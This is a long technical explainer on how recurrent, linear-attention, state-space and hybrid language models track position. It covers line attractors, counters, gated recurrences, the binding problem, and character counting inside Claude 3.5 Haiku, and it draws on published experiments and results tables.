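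Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which averaged about 175 words. The roughly 500 fixed points they found lay along a curve, called a line attractor. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. One direction had an eigenvalue close to 1 and retained information for about 1,000 words. The next two directions retained it for about 100 words, and the rest faded faster. The researchers found similar dynamics in four types of recurrent cell and on three data sets.

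Neither a line attractor nor a rotating clock loses information over time, but when the input stops, the line attractor's state stays where it is while the clock's state keeps moving. On the line attractor, "delicious" has the same effect whether it is the tenth word or the hundredth, so the network records how positive the review is but not when it read each word.

More complicated classification tasks require more directions of this kind. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), an earlier paper by Aitken and several of the same colleagues, found that a network that sorts texts into N categories accumulates evidence in a shape with N corners and N − 1 dimensions. The encoder's content components in one-to-one translation have the same shape. According to the paper, just adding up evidence can't solve tasks such as translation, where order matters. Researchers still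 draw on this work to explain recurrent classifiers, as in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

Recurrent networks can track relative position using directions in their hidden state along which activity decays quickly. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The trained network had a line attractor and separate directions along which the effects of these two words decayed. It could use these directions to track how recently "not" had occurred. Because "not" can occur anywhere, averaging hidden states at each position would mostly miss this signal.

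### Counting words

A line attractor can become a counter if every word pushes the state in the same direction. With A = 1 along the line, the positional component follows

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + B x̄

so it moves in a straight line at a constant speed. In the sentiment networks, the average word vector was almost zero, which leaves little to cause such a drift.

A recurrent network can count the words in an individual text accurately only if each word adds the same amount to its state. If half the words add 0.5 and half add 1.5, the average state across texts after 20 words is exactly 20, but the state for an individual text typically differs from 20 by about 2.2. A network can therefore have a perfectly straight positional component and still count inaccurately in individual texts.

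Whether a network can count reliably depends on its cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared LSTMs with GRUs. An LSTM has a memory cell c that follows

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the new value g lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the cell can go up or down by 1 at each step, without limit. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value:

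h_t = z_t h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) g_t

Its state always stays between −1 and 1. With finite precision, it eventually runs out of distinct values for a count.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM developed a visible counter and worked up to n = 256, after which it accepted strings with one b too many. The GRU already made this mistake at n = 39, well within its training range.

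The LSTM failed because its gates were not quite at 1, so small errors accumulated. For example, if the cell rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, the count is off by one after 100 pairs. A counter for position has the same weakness, even though it adds the same amount for every token.

Counters also occur in networks trained on natural language. *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) found that a group of hidden units in recurrent translation networks controls the length of the output. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes this mechanism as similar to a counter that goes up while the encoder reads and down while the decoder writes.

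### Networks trained to measure time

Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained recurrent networks of 256 units to reproduce time intervals. Each network received two pulses and, after a waiting period, a "go" signal. The time from the "go" signal to the network's response had to match the time between the two pulses.

After the first pulse, the network's state followed nearly the same path in every trial, and the point it had reached when the second pulse arrived encoded the interval. Without noise, the paths would have to be identical, because the trials don't differ until the second pulse. The more informative result is that the paths stayed close together when Bi and Zhou added noise.

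During the wait, the network stored the interval as a position along an approximate line attractor. After the "go" signal, the network's state began to move again, at a speed in the main timing directions that was inversely proportional to the stored interval. One network can therefore measure time through changes in its state and then hold that state nearly still to remember the result.

A clock with adjustable speed is useful, but averaging over texts can hide it. Suppose the state turns by 18 degrees per step in half of the texts and by 36 degrees in the other half. At step 10, the first group has made half a turn and the second a full turn. The two groups are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre, even though the clock is perfectly regular in every text. Averaging can't hide an added encoding this way at the input, because every text receives the same vector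 at step 10.

In another task, the network had to remember a location as well as an interval. The main directions for elapsed time and location were nearly perpendicular, though this is again weak evidence in 256 dimensions. The interaction between time and location also explained less variance than either did alone. A simple decoder trained to read elapsed time at one location could read it at others with better than chance accuracy.

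Networks produced temporal signals even when the task didn't require timing, although these signals were weaker. The signals became stronger when the delay had a fixed length, which made its end predictable. A language model that has to predict where a text ends may have a similar reason to track position.

### Supplying position to a recurrent network

Morita (2024), in *Positional Encoding Helps Recurrent Neural Networks Handle a Large Vocabulary*, found that supplying position to a recurrent network can help considerably, even though the network can generate position on its own. He trained networks to read 64 random integers and output them in reverse order, with or without a sinusoidal encoding alongside each input.

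With positional encoding, GRUs achieved over 95% accuracy with vocabularies of 32 to 256 integers, and LSTMs did so with vocabularies of 256 to 16,384. Without it, accuracy fell as the vocabulary grew. More training, larger batches or a larger model did not raise accuracy to the level reached with the encoding.

Rare inputs caused much of the difficulty. When Morita made half the integers less frequent in training, a network without the encoding could still recall a rare integer surrounded by frequent ones. But a GRU had trouble recalling even a frequent integer when all the others were rare. Adding position information made both types of network much less sensitive to how rare the surrounding integers were.

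Morita traced the effect to training. He took pairs of sequences with the same first integer and measured how the final state depended on the state after that integer. The more this dependence varied with the integers in between, the less consistent the training signal was. Rare integers made the signal less consistent, and positional encoding reduced this problem. This shows that positional encoding can make learning easier, but not that the networks without it had lost track of position. They may have represented the position but failed to retrieve the right integer.

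### When the clock is disturbed

A recurrent network's position signal is also more vulnerable to errors, since an error in one hidden state can carry over to the next. In the attention-only network, changing the hidden state at position 7 doesn't affect the state at position 8, because the network computes each from its own input. In a transformer, attention can pass the change on to other positions, but it can't alter the position vectors that the model adds to their inputs.

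In a linear recurrent network, a disturbance δ becomes A^k δ after k steps. If r is below 1, the disturbance fades, but the clock fades too. A non-linear network can reduce the disturbance without losing the clock by pulling the state back towards its usual path. Similarly, in the line attractors of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, states settle near a fixed point within a few steps when there is no input.

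The network cannot correct a shift along the path in this way. If a disturbance moves the clock from its state at step 7 to its state at step 8, the network has no record of the mistake and will stay one step ahead unless the input provides new information. The human sense of time may have a related weakness. Bi and Zhou cite evidence that people judge the interval between two sounds less accurately when a distracting sound comes shortly before the first. In one model, this happens because the distractor pushes the brain's state away from the usual starting point of the path.

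### Beyond the training length

A recurrent network can always compute a state for the next position by applying F again, but that state may be unlike any that occurred in training. A rotating clock's states stay on the same circle, so they remain similar to those from training, although the network can't distinguish one turn from the next. Past the training length, a counter's state moves further from those seen in training with every step.

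Newman and colleagues showed how tracking position can affect other information in the state. They trained LSTMs on strings of nested brackets, where the network must remember which kinds of bracket are still open. Some networks also had to predict an end marker. Networks with and without the end marker all closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths. On strings ten times as long, those with it scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and those without it scored between 0.86 and 0.98.

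In both cases, the hidden states formed clusters according to which brackets were open. The end marker stretched each cluster along a line, with early positions at one end and late positions at the other. On longer strings, the states bunched up at the late ends or fell outside the clusters. Newman and colleagues suggest that the network's dynamics break down there, but they did not test this by removing the positional direction. The states still held some content, since a linear probe could detect with at least 90% accuracy whether every bracket was closed. In German-to-English translation, omitting the end marker helped less consistently.

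*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes a similar explanation, that recurrent models fail on long inputs because training covers only some of the states they can reach. The paper tested this on Mamba-2 models, which are recurrent models with a linear state update, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The researchers continued training from a wider range of initial states, including states that the models reach when they process text. After 100 more training steps, the models could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. Such a quick improvement suggests that the models' existing way of tracking position was adequate and that they only lacked training on the states that occur later in a text.

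## What changes when recurrence is linear or is combined with attention?

Several recent language models replace most of their attention layers with linear recurrences. Like the networks in the previous section, these layers carry a state from one step to the next. Because the update is linear, their output is also a weighted sum over earlier positions, as in attention. The factors that update the state appear in the weights, where a positional encoding would otherwise act. In most current designs these factors depend on the words, so the effective distance between two words depends on content as well as on the number of tokens.

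### Unrolling the recurrence

Linear attention keeps a matrix S as its state. At each step it multiplies the old state by a gate G_t, adds the product of the current key and value, and reads out the result with the current query:

S_t = G_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

output_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Starting from an empty state, three steps give

S_3 = k_3 v_3ᵀ + G_3 k_2 v_2ᵀ + G_3 G_2 k_1 v_1ᵀ

Each term stores one value under one key. The query turns the key part of every term into a single number, so in general

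output_t = Σ_s w_ts v_s, with w_ts = q_tᵀ G_t G_(t−1) … G_(s+1) k_s

State-space models, which come from the theory of dynamical systems, have the same form. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of the earlier model Mamba-2 as

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Here B_t acts as the key, the input x_t as the value and C_t as the query. The gate α_t is a number between 0 and 1, and γ_t scales the new entry.

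A non-linear recurrent network can't be rewritten this way, because its update can't be split into a sum of one term from the old state and one from the new word. Softmax attention has a recurrent form, but the one Nowak and colleagues give keeps a separate pair of running totals for every possible query, whereas linear attention uses one matrix for all queries.

The weights w_ts don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and needn't sum to 1. So when a text repeats a single token, linear attention without gates gives t(q · k)v, which grows with every token, while softmax attention gives the same output at every position. Later layers may not receive this count, however. The model in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rescales the output of each recurrent head to a standard size, which removes the factor t and leaves only the direction of v.

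### Fixed rotation and fixed decay

If the gate is the same rotation R at every step, the product contains t − s copies of it:

w_ts = q_tᵀ R^(t−s) k_s

This is the rotary alignment score, apart from the direction of rotation, which is a matter of convention. *PaTH Attention* (2025) starts instead from a family of position encodings defined as products of matrices, and also obtains rotary encoding when all the matrices are equal.

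A rotation can distinguish odd positions from even ones at any length, which a masked transformer without encodings can't do. If R is a half-turn and every text starts with the same marker, the marker's weight at position t is (−1)^(t−1) times a constant, so its sign alternates between odd and even positions.

If the gate is instead a fixed number g between 0 and 1, the weight becomes

w_ts = g^(t−s) (q_t · k_s)

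ALiBi has nearly the same effect in a transformer. It subtracts m(t − s) from the alignment score, which multiplies the weight before rescaling by g^(t−s), where g = e^(−m). At g = 0.9, a token's influence falls to 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. According to Lahoti and colleagues, RetNet, an earlier model, combined a fixed decay with a fixed rotation.

### When words set the distance

Mamba-2 computes its gate from the current token. The token determines a step size Δ_t, and the gate is α_t = e^(−aΔ_t), where a is a positive constant. The step size also scales the new entry, so

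w_ts = Δ_s e^(−a(Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t)) (q_t · k_s)

Suppose a is 1, ordinary words have a step size of 0.1, and a full stop has a step size of 2. Over five ordinary words, the exponential falls to e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If one of the five tokens is a full stop, the exponential falls to e^(−2.4), or 0.09, as it would over 24 ordinary words.

In Mamba-2, the decay from position s to position t depends only on τ_t − τ_s, where τ_t is the sum of all step sizes up to position t. Mamba-2 therefore has a relative encoding, but of τ instead of t. If every token had the same step size, τ would be proportional to position, but in real text it also depends on which words have occurred.

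In rotary attention, content also changes the effect of distance, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues showed, but only the content of the query and the key. In Mamba-2, the words between them also change the weight. Their order doesn't affect the decay, because the decay is a product of numbers, which can be multiplied in any order.

Mamba-3 adds a rotation whose angle also depends on the token. Lahoti and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a rotary encoding with data-dependent angles. They test it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A state can track this by making a half-turn at every 1 and staying still at every 0. A fixed rotation turns by the same angle at every token, so it can track whether the string's length is even or odd, but not whether the number of 1s is.

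The models trained on short strings and were tested on longer ones. On the scale used here, guessing scores about 0:

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Mamba-3, fixed rotation | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |

The arithmetic is modular, so it also involves going around a circle. Lahoti and colleagues describe Mamba-2 as no better than guessing, which is accurate for two of the three tasks. The comparison supports the derivation but provides little evidence about ordinary text. Their language-modelling ablation varies other components but keeps the rotation, and they note that researchers had generally found rotating states unhelpful for language.

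### Gates that erase

In the designs so far, old entries fade or turn but never make way for new ones. DeltaNet, another form of linear attention, first looks up the value that the state holds under the new key and then moves it towards the new value. With keys of length 1 and a write strength β_t, the update is

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_t − S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

Collecting the terms that contain the old state gives the gate G_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ.

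Suppose a text sets A to 1, B to 5 and then A to 3, with perpendicular keys for A and B and β = 1. In DeltaNet, a later query for A returns 3, because the third step erased the 1. With a fixed decay of 0.9 and no erasing, the same query directly after the third step would return 3 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.81. DeltaNet's answer stays at 3 however many tokens follow, as long as their keys are perpendicular to A's. So the gate preserves the order of words with similar keys but not the number of tokens between them.

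The order of the words in between can now affect the weight as well, because matrices of this kind generally give different products in different orders. Current models combine erasing with decay:

| Model | Gate G_t |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | I |
| RetNet | fixed decay × fixed rotation |
| Mamba-2 | α_t |
| Mamba-3 | α_t × rotation by a token-dependent angle |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ |
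| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) |

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer of Kimi Linear, has a separate decay for each of the 128 entries of a key. Zhang and colleagues compare these decays to the different frequencies of rotary encoding. An entry that decays by half at every step can respond only to close neighbours, while one that decays by 1% can match content over a hundred tokens or so. Barbero and colleagues found a similar split between fast and slow rotary pairs in Gemma, but in KDA each decay also depends on the words.

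The range of β also matters, because at β = 2 the gate reverses the sign of whatever the state holds under the key, which lets the model compute parity. A version of Gated DeltaNet that allows such reversals scored 100 on parity in Lahoti and colleagues' comparison. Kimi Linear keeps β below 1, whereas *LOCI* (2026), which uses KDA as the memory of a world model, lets it approach 2.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer models to repeat random tokens in reverse order. KDA had the highest accuracy as the length increased from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba-2, which only decays its state, failed. Like Morita's reversal task, this task requires a network to retrieve the right item as well as track order, so it doesn't isolate positional information.

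Besides gates, many of these layers get order information from a short convolution applied first. It combines the last few tokens using a separate weight for each offset, so it acts as a relative encoding for nearby tokens. Removing it from Kimi Linear raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70. Mamba-3 works without one, but its update contains a similar operation over two tokens.

### The same gates before a softmax

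A feed-forward model can use these products as well. The Forgetting Transformer computes a forget gate f_u between 0 and 1 from each token u and adds the logarithms of the gates to the alignment score. As *PaTH Attention* writes it, the weight is proportional to

(f_(s+1) × … × f_t) exp(q_t · k_s)

Softmax attention with a constant forget gate is equivalent to ALiBi. If the gates depend on the tokens instead, the effective distance between two positions varies with the content between them, as in Mamba-2. However, the softmax weights sum to one, so a text that repeats a single token still produces the same output at every position.

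The product has to stay outside the exponential. Putting Mamba-2's whole weight through a softmax would instead give exp((f_(s+1) × … × f_t) q_t · k_s), and *PaTH Attention* reports that this version performed much worse in preliminary experiments. A likely reason is that a small product moves scores toward 0, and therefore moves weights toward 1 before rescaling. If the product has fallen to 0.01, for example, a key with a score of −4 gets a weight of exp(−0.04), or 0.96, instead of the 0.02 it would get without forgetting. The many distant tokens in a long text therefore end up with weights near 1 instead of 0.

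PaTH itself puts erasing gates inside the alignment score:

a_ts = k_sᵀ H_(s+1) … H_t q_t, with H_u = I − β_u w_u w_uᵀ

The model computes the direction w_u and strength β_u from token u. In language models with 760 million parameters, PaTH outperformed both rotary encoding and the Forgetting Transformer. Adding forget gates to PaTH improved results further, particularly on texts longer than those in training.

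PaTH also weakens the distinction between a growing cache and a recurrent state. For each new token, an efficient implementation of PaTH adds a key to the cache and multiplies all the earlier keys by that token's matrix, but leaves the cached values unchanged.

### Attention layers without an encoding

A state of fixed size can't store every detail of a long text. Many models therefore combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, which can look up any earlier token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such hybrids. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers.

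Kimi Linear has about three KDA layers for each attention layer. Its attention layers use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention without the rotary part, so no layer has an explicit position encoding. The attention layers still have a causal mask, which can supply positional information by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that this design leaves positional information entirely to the KDA layers.

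*Chimera* (2026), an image generator, is a clearer case. It also alternates KDA with attention and has no position encoding, but its attention is bidirectional. Without a causal mask, the attention layers can use the arrangement of an image only if other parts of the network, such as the KDA layers, have already written it into the hidden states.

To test the choice, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of Kimi Linear with rotary encoding in its attention layers. Both versions have 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives their scores on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, along with those of a model that uses attention in every layer:

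| Test | Attention only | Hybrid, rotary | Hybrid, no encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| LongBench V2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight scores | 52.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Omitting the rotary encoding raised the average score by 2.7 points, although the rotary version did slightly better on two tests. On short texts the two versions scored similarly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rotary attention overemphasises short-range order, making the model harder to adapt to long texts.

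The experiment didn't measure how much positional information each layer contributes. The rotary version could also have lost points because it was poorly adapted to longer texts. The models were first trained on 4,096 tokens at a time, and extending rotary encoding beyond the training length usually requires changing its frequencies. The experiment does show that a large hybrid can work without an explicit encoding.

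Newer models have kept the design. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that appeared in July 2026, combines 69 KDA layers with 24 attention layers and has no position encoding in any of them. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it the first frontier-level model of this kind that he knows of. He writes that other recent architectures tend to keep rotary encoding in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and omit it in layers that attend to the whole text. SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, attributes K3's positional information to the KDA recurrence.

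Omitting the encoding doesn't guarantee that a hybrid will handle longer texts. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 tokens at a time and asked them to find a short item hidden in a text. Their hybrids had five recurrent layers for each attention layer, with no encoding in the attention:

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary | 100% | 0% |
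| Mamba-3 | 100% | 88% |
| Mamba-3 hybrid | 100% | 36% |
| Mamba-3 hybrid, normalised output | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary hybrid did worse than Mamba-3 alone at 4,096 tokens. Normalising the output of the recurrent layers solved the problem on this test, though accuracy on a harder version reached only 57%. Normalisation may help because the size of an unnormalised output can depend on how many tokens the state has added up, so later layers receive unfamiliar values in longer texts. Lahoti and colleagues call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive, and they didn't compare hybrids with and without rotary encoding.

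### What averaging should reveal

Neither the Mamba-3 and Kimi Linear papers nor *PaTH Attention* reports positional components or position probes for these models. They evaluate the designs by perplexity and task accuracy. The unrolled recurrence does predict what the positional component of a first layer should look like, at least if the words are independent and every position has the same mix of them. With a fixed decay g, the average output before normalisation is

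μ_t = a + (g + g² + … + g^(t−1)) b

Here a is the average contribution of the current token, and b is the average of (q · k)v when the query comes from one token and the key and value from another. Unless b is zero, the positional component moves along a straight line and gradually stops. At g = 0.9 it covers over 99% of the distance within 50 tokens, but at g = 0.999 only 63% after 1,000. Heads with different decays would together trace a smooth curve that changes most near the start of a text.

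A gate that depends on the words produces the same kind of curve as a fixed gate, because the average of a product of independent gates is the product of their averages. The positional component therefore can't show whether a model uses a fixed or a variable distance. The difference appears in the remainder, where each text's decay has its own τ.

As with recurrent clocks of variable speed, averaging across texts can hide a token-dependent rotation almost completely. Suppose half the tokens rotate the state by 60 degrees and the other half leave it unchanged. The state keeps its length in every text, but the average state across texts shrinks by 13% at each step and falls to 6% of its original length after 20 tokens. In the parity example, where each 1 rotates the state by 180 degrees, the average is zero from the first random token onwards.

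Order can also reach the attention layers of a hybrid without a positional component. Take perpendicular values of length 1 and let a recurrent layer add them up with a fixed decay g. Well into a text, the cosine between its outputs at two positions d tokens apart is

cos(output_t, output_(t−d)) = g^d

At g = 0.9, this cosine is 0.35 for any two positions ten tokens apart, wherever they are in the text. Under a causal mask with uniform attention, it is 0.995 for positions 1,000 and 1,010. A decaying recurrence can therefore give later attention layers a measure of distance that doesn't weaken as the text gets longer, which may be why hybrids work well without a positional encoding. If so, removing the positional component from the queries and keys of these attention layers, as Dong and colleagues did in transformers, should do much less damage than removing the recurrent layers' output.

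## When can position and content not be pulled apart?

The sum of a position vector and a word vector can describe one word in one place. But a network can't store several words and their order in a single vector by adding all their word and position vectors together, because the sum doesn't preserve which position belongs to which word. Researchers call this the binding problem. A separate difficulty arises when the relevant position is a token's place in a line, sentence or list rather than its index (its number in the text), because the words themselves then help determine the position.

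### Two words in one vector

Take A = (1, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 0) as word vectors, and p_1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) and p_2 = (0, 0, 0, 1) as position vectors. A network that stores "A first, B second" as one sum gets

A + p_1 + B + p_2 = (1, 1, 1, 1)

For "B first, A second", the sum is B + p_1 + A + p_2, which is the same vector as for "A first, B second". Other choices of vectors don't help, because reordering the terms never changes a sum.

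Multiplying each word by its position before adding solves the problem. Shorten A and p_1 to (1, 0), and B and p_2 to (0, 1). The product A p_1ᵀ is then a 2 × 2 matrix, with a row for each word and a column for each position. The two orders give different matrices, written here with a semicolon between the rows:

A p_1ᵀ + B p_2ᵀ = [1 0; 0 1]

B p_1ᵀ + A p_2ᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

Multiplying either matrix by p_1 recovers the first word, which is (1, 0) for the first matrix and (0, 1) for the second. This works exactly whenever the position vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

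Smolensky introduced such codes in 1990 under the name of tensor product representations. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, write them as

Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

where the filler f_i is an item, such as a word, and the role r_i is its place in a structure. The role can be a position in a sequence, but also a branch of a sentence's grammatical tree. The additive code is a special case. If every filler and role has an extra entry equal to 1, their product contains both vectors unchanged. The disadvantage of products is their size. Word vectors with 100 entries and position vectors with 10 need 1,000 entries when multiplied, but at most 110 when added.

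### Why attention avoids the problem

A transformer can add position vectors to word vectors without losing the order because each token keeps its own vector. In the four-entry example, "A B" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), while "B A" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). A head whose query matches p_1 attends mostly to the first vector and copies whichever word is there. Attention provides the multiplication missing from the sum, since it scales each value by a weight that can depend on position.

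The problem returns when one position has to store several words for later layers. A single head that gives two words equal weight loses their order again. Two heads can preserve it if each copies one of the words into its own set of directions:

W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2

If a word's position determines which matrix multiplies it, the result is a tensor product representation after a linear map. Induction heads rely on this kind of representation because the hidden state at "Curie", for example, has to store the preceding "Marie" in a form that later layers can distinguish from the current word.

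A recurrent network without attention has to pass the whole sequence through its final state, so it can't keep words and their positions in separate vectors and has to encode them together. A linear recurrence does this automatically. A word that occurred n steps ago has passed through the recurrent matrix n times, so its contribution to the state depends on both the word and n. In linear attention, the matrix state Σ k_t v_tᵀ is a tensor product representation, with the keys as roles.

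### Repeating digits from one state

McCoy and colleagues looked for such codes in trained GRUs. An encoder read up to six digits, and a decoder had to repeat them from the encoder's final state, a vector with 60 entries. They fitted a tensor product representation to the encoder's states under several hypotheses about the roles. They then replaced the encoder with the fitted formula, left the decoder unchanged and measured how often the decoder still produced the right sequence. The original network was right 99.9% of the time.

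| Role of each digit | Accuracy with the formula |
|---|---|
| Position from the start and from the end | over 99% |
| Position from the start | 87% |
| Position from the end | 11% |

Treating all positions alike also did poorly, because reproducing an order requires distinguishing positions. The formula works with a decoder that was never trained on its output, so it must retain nearly everything the decoder uses.

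The low score in the last row also rules out the explanation that the encoder works as a linear recurrence with a fixed matrix. In such a recurrence, a digit's contribution depends only on how many steps ago it occurred, so counting positions from the end would fit perfectly. In the GRU, the contribution depends mainly on how many digits came before it, which the gates make possible.

The result was different for four networks that encode natural sentences. On three of McCoy and colleagues' four comparison tasks, a formula that ignored word order reproduced the networks' decisions about as well as one that included positions. On the fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, a formula with tree positions matched 76% of the decisions of SPINN, an encoder that builds sentences up as trees, while the formula without order matched 58%. McCoy and colleagues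 suspect that these encoders store mostly which words occurred, plus some incomplete structure, but mention that the encoders could also use a role scheme they didn't test.

### Order stored as size

Giving every position its own direction takes many dimensions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that small GRUs use a more compact code. Their networks had to repeat up to nine random symbols, each drawn from a set of 30. This gives 270 combinations of symbol and position, far more than the 64 entries in the state of one of the smaller networks.

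In these networks, a symbol's vector has nearly the same direction at every position but is smaller at later positions. Suppose A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and the scales are 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. Then "A B" becomes (1, 0.1) and "B A" becomes (0.1, 1). The largest entry identifies the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's vector leaves the second symbol's entry as the largest, and the same step can be repeated for longer sequences. The trained network can do the subtraction because it receives each symbol it has produced as its next input. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the decoder removes one layer at a time.

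To test which code a network uses, they edited its final state to change one or more symbols and checked whether it then produced the intended sequence. The table gives the success rates of three kinds of edit:

| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
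| Same direction, different scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row shows that scaling also works in the largest networks, even though these have separate directions for each position, so a successful edit alone doesn't identify the code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales, which can differ between units, imitate the way those networks close their gates one after another. The evidence for the onion code in the small networks is that scaling works and the other two edits fail.

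The state is approximately a weighted sum of symbol vectors, although Csordás and colleagues call the code non-linear. This sum resembles a tensor product representation whose position vectors differ mainly in length. Reading it requires a non-linear procedure, because a linear map can't separate position vectors that point the same way. The code suits only tasks that recall items in order or in reverse, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers or state-space models learn it.

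### Counting characters in a line

Many texts have lines of limited width, and a language model has to predict where each line ends. The token index is a poor guide because tokens vary in length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the task. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the usual width and decide whether the next word fits.

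Averaging hidden states by character count instead of token index produced a twisting curve for counts from 1 to 150, and six directions contained 95% of the variance in these averages. An additive split therefore works here, provided the researcher groups the hidden states by the right kind of position.

To check that the model uses this signal, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in a line of 42 characters. They subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for another:

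h_new = h − μ_42 + μ_c

Changing only the part along the six directions altered whether the model predicted a line break. Removing these directions had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break.

Attention heads in the first layer roughly count the characters since the last line break. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, which indicates how many tokens have passed. The heads convert this token count to characters, using an average of about four per token, and correct for the lengths of the tokens they attend to. The next layer refines the estimate.

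Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so the alignment score peaks when the count is slightly below the width. The sinusoidal encoding lets a head find a token at a fixed offset in the same way. A single head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

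The count also depends on what the text contains. In listings of changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a place from which counting should start. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose, some heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model predicted the next line break much less reliably. The model's internal count can therefore differ even when the token index and the number of characters are the same.

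T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for this signal in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. At each model's best layer, a linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. GPT-2 models also predicted at most 20% of line breaks correctly, while Gemma-2-9B predicted 78%. Yet GPT-2 had one of the strongest positional components in Song and Zhong's comparison, so a clear signal for token index is weak evidence that a model tracks other kinds of position. T-Tech attributes the differences mainly to training data, because the small Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2. Its probes don't test whether the open models use the signal.

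### How averaging by token index hides the count

Averaging these hidden states by token index would almost erase the character count. Suppose every line has 40 characters and the model stores the count as an angle on a circle, with one full turn per line. Suppose also that token lengths are independent, with a mean of four characters and a standard deviation of two.

After 25 tokens, the total number of characters has a standard deviation of 2 × √25 = 10, or a quarter of a line. The texts are then at different points on the circle, so the average of their vectors is only 29% as long as the vector in each text. After 100 tokens, the standard deviation is half a line and the average is less than 1% as long. If the texts are windows cut at random from longer documents, which is advisable because of the word-frequency problem, even the first token can be anywhere in a line, so the average contains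 no information about the character count.

### First, second and third in a list

Models also track order of mention. Consider a text in which Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to link each name to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it adds the same kind of tag to both members of a pair:

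state of name = f(name) + b(k)

state of country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, and b(k) and c(k) are the tag vectors for names and countries. The model answers by finding the country whose tag matches that of the name in the question.

They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. First they changed the rotary positions of the two names' hidden states, in effect moving them past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the link doesn't depend on where the states are in the text. Then they swapped the two countries' tags by adding and subtracting average differences. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now linked each name to the other country. Swapping the tags of both names and countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

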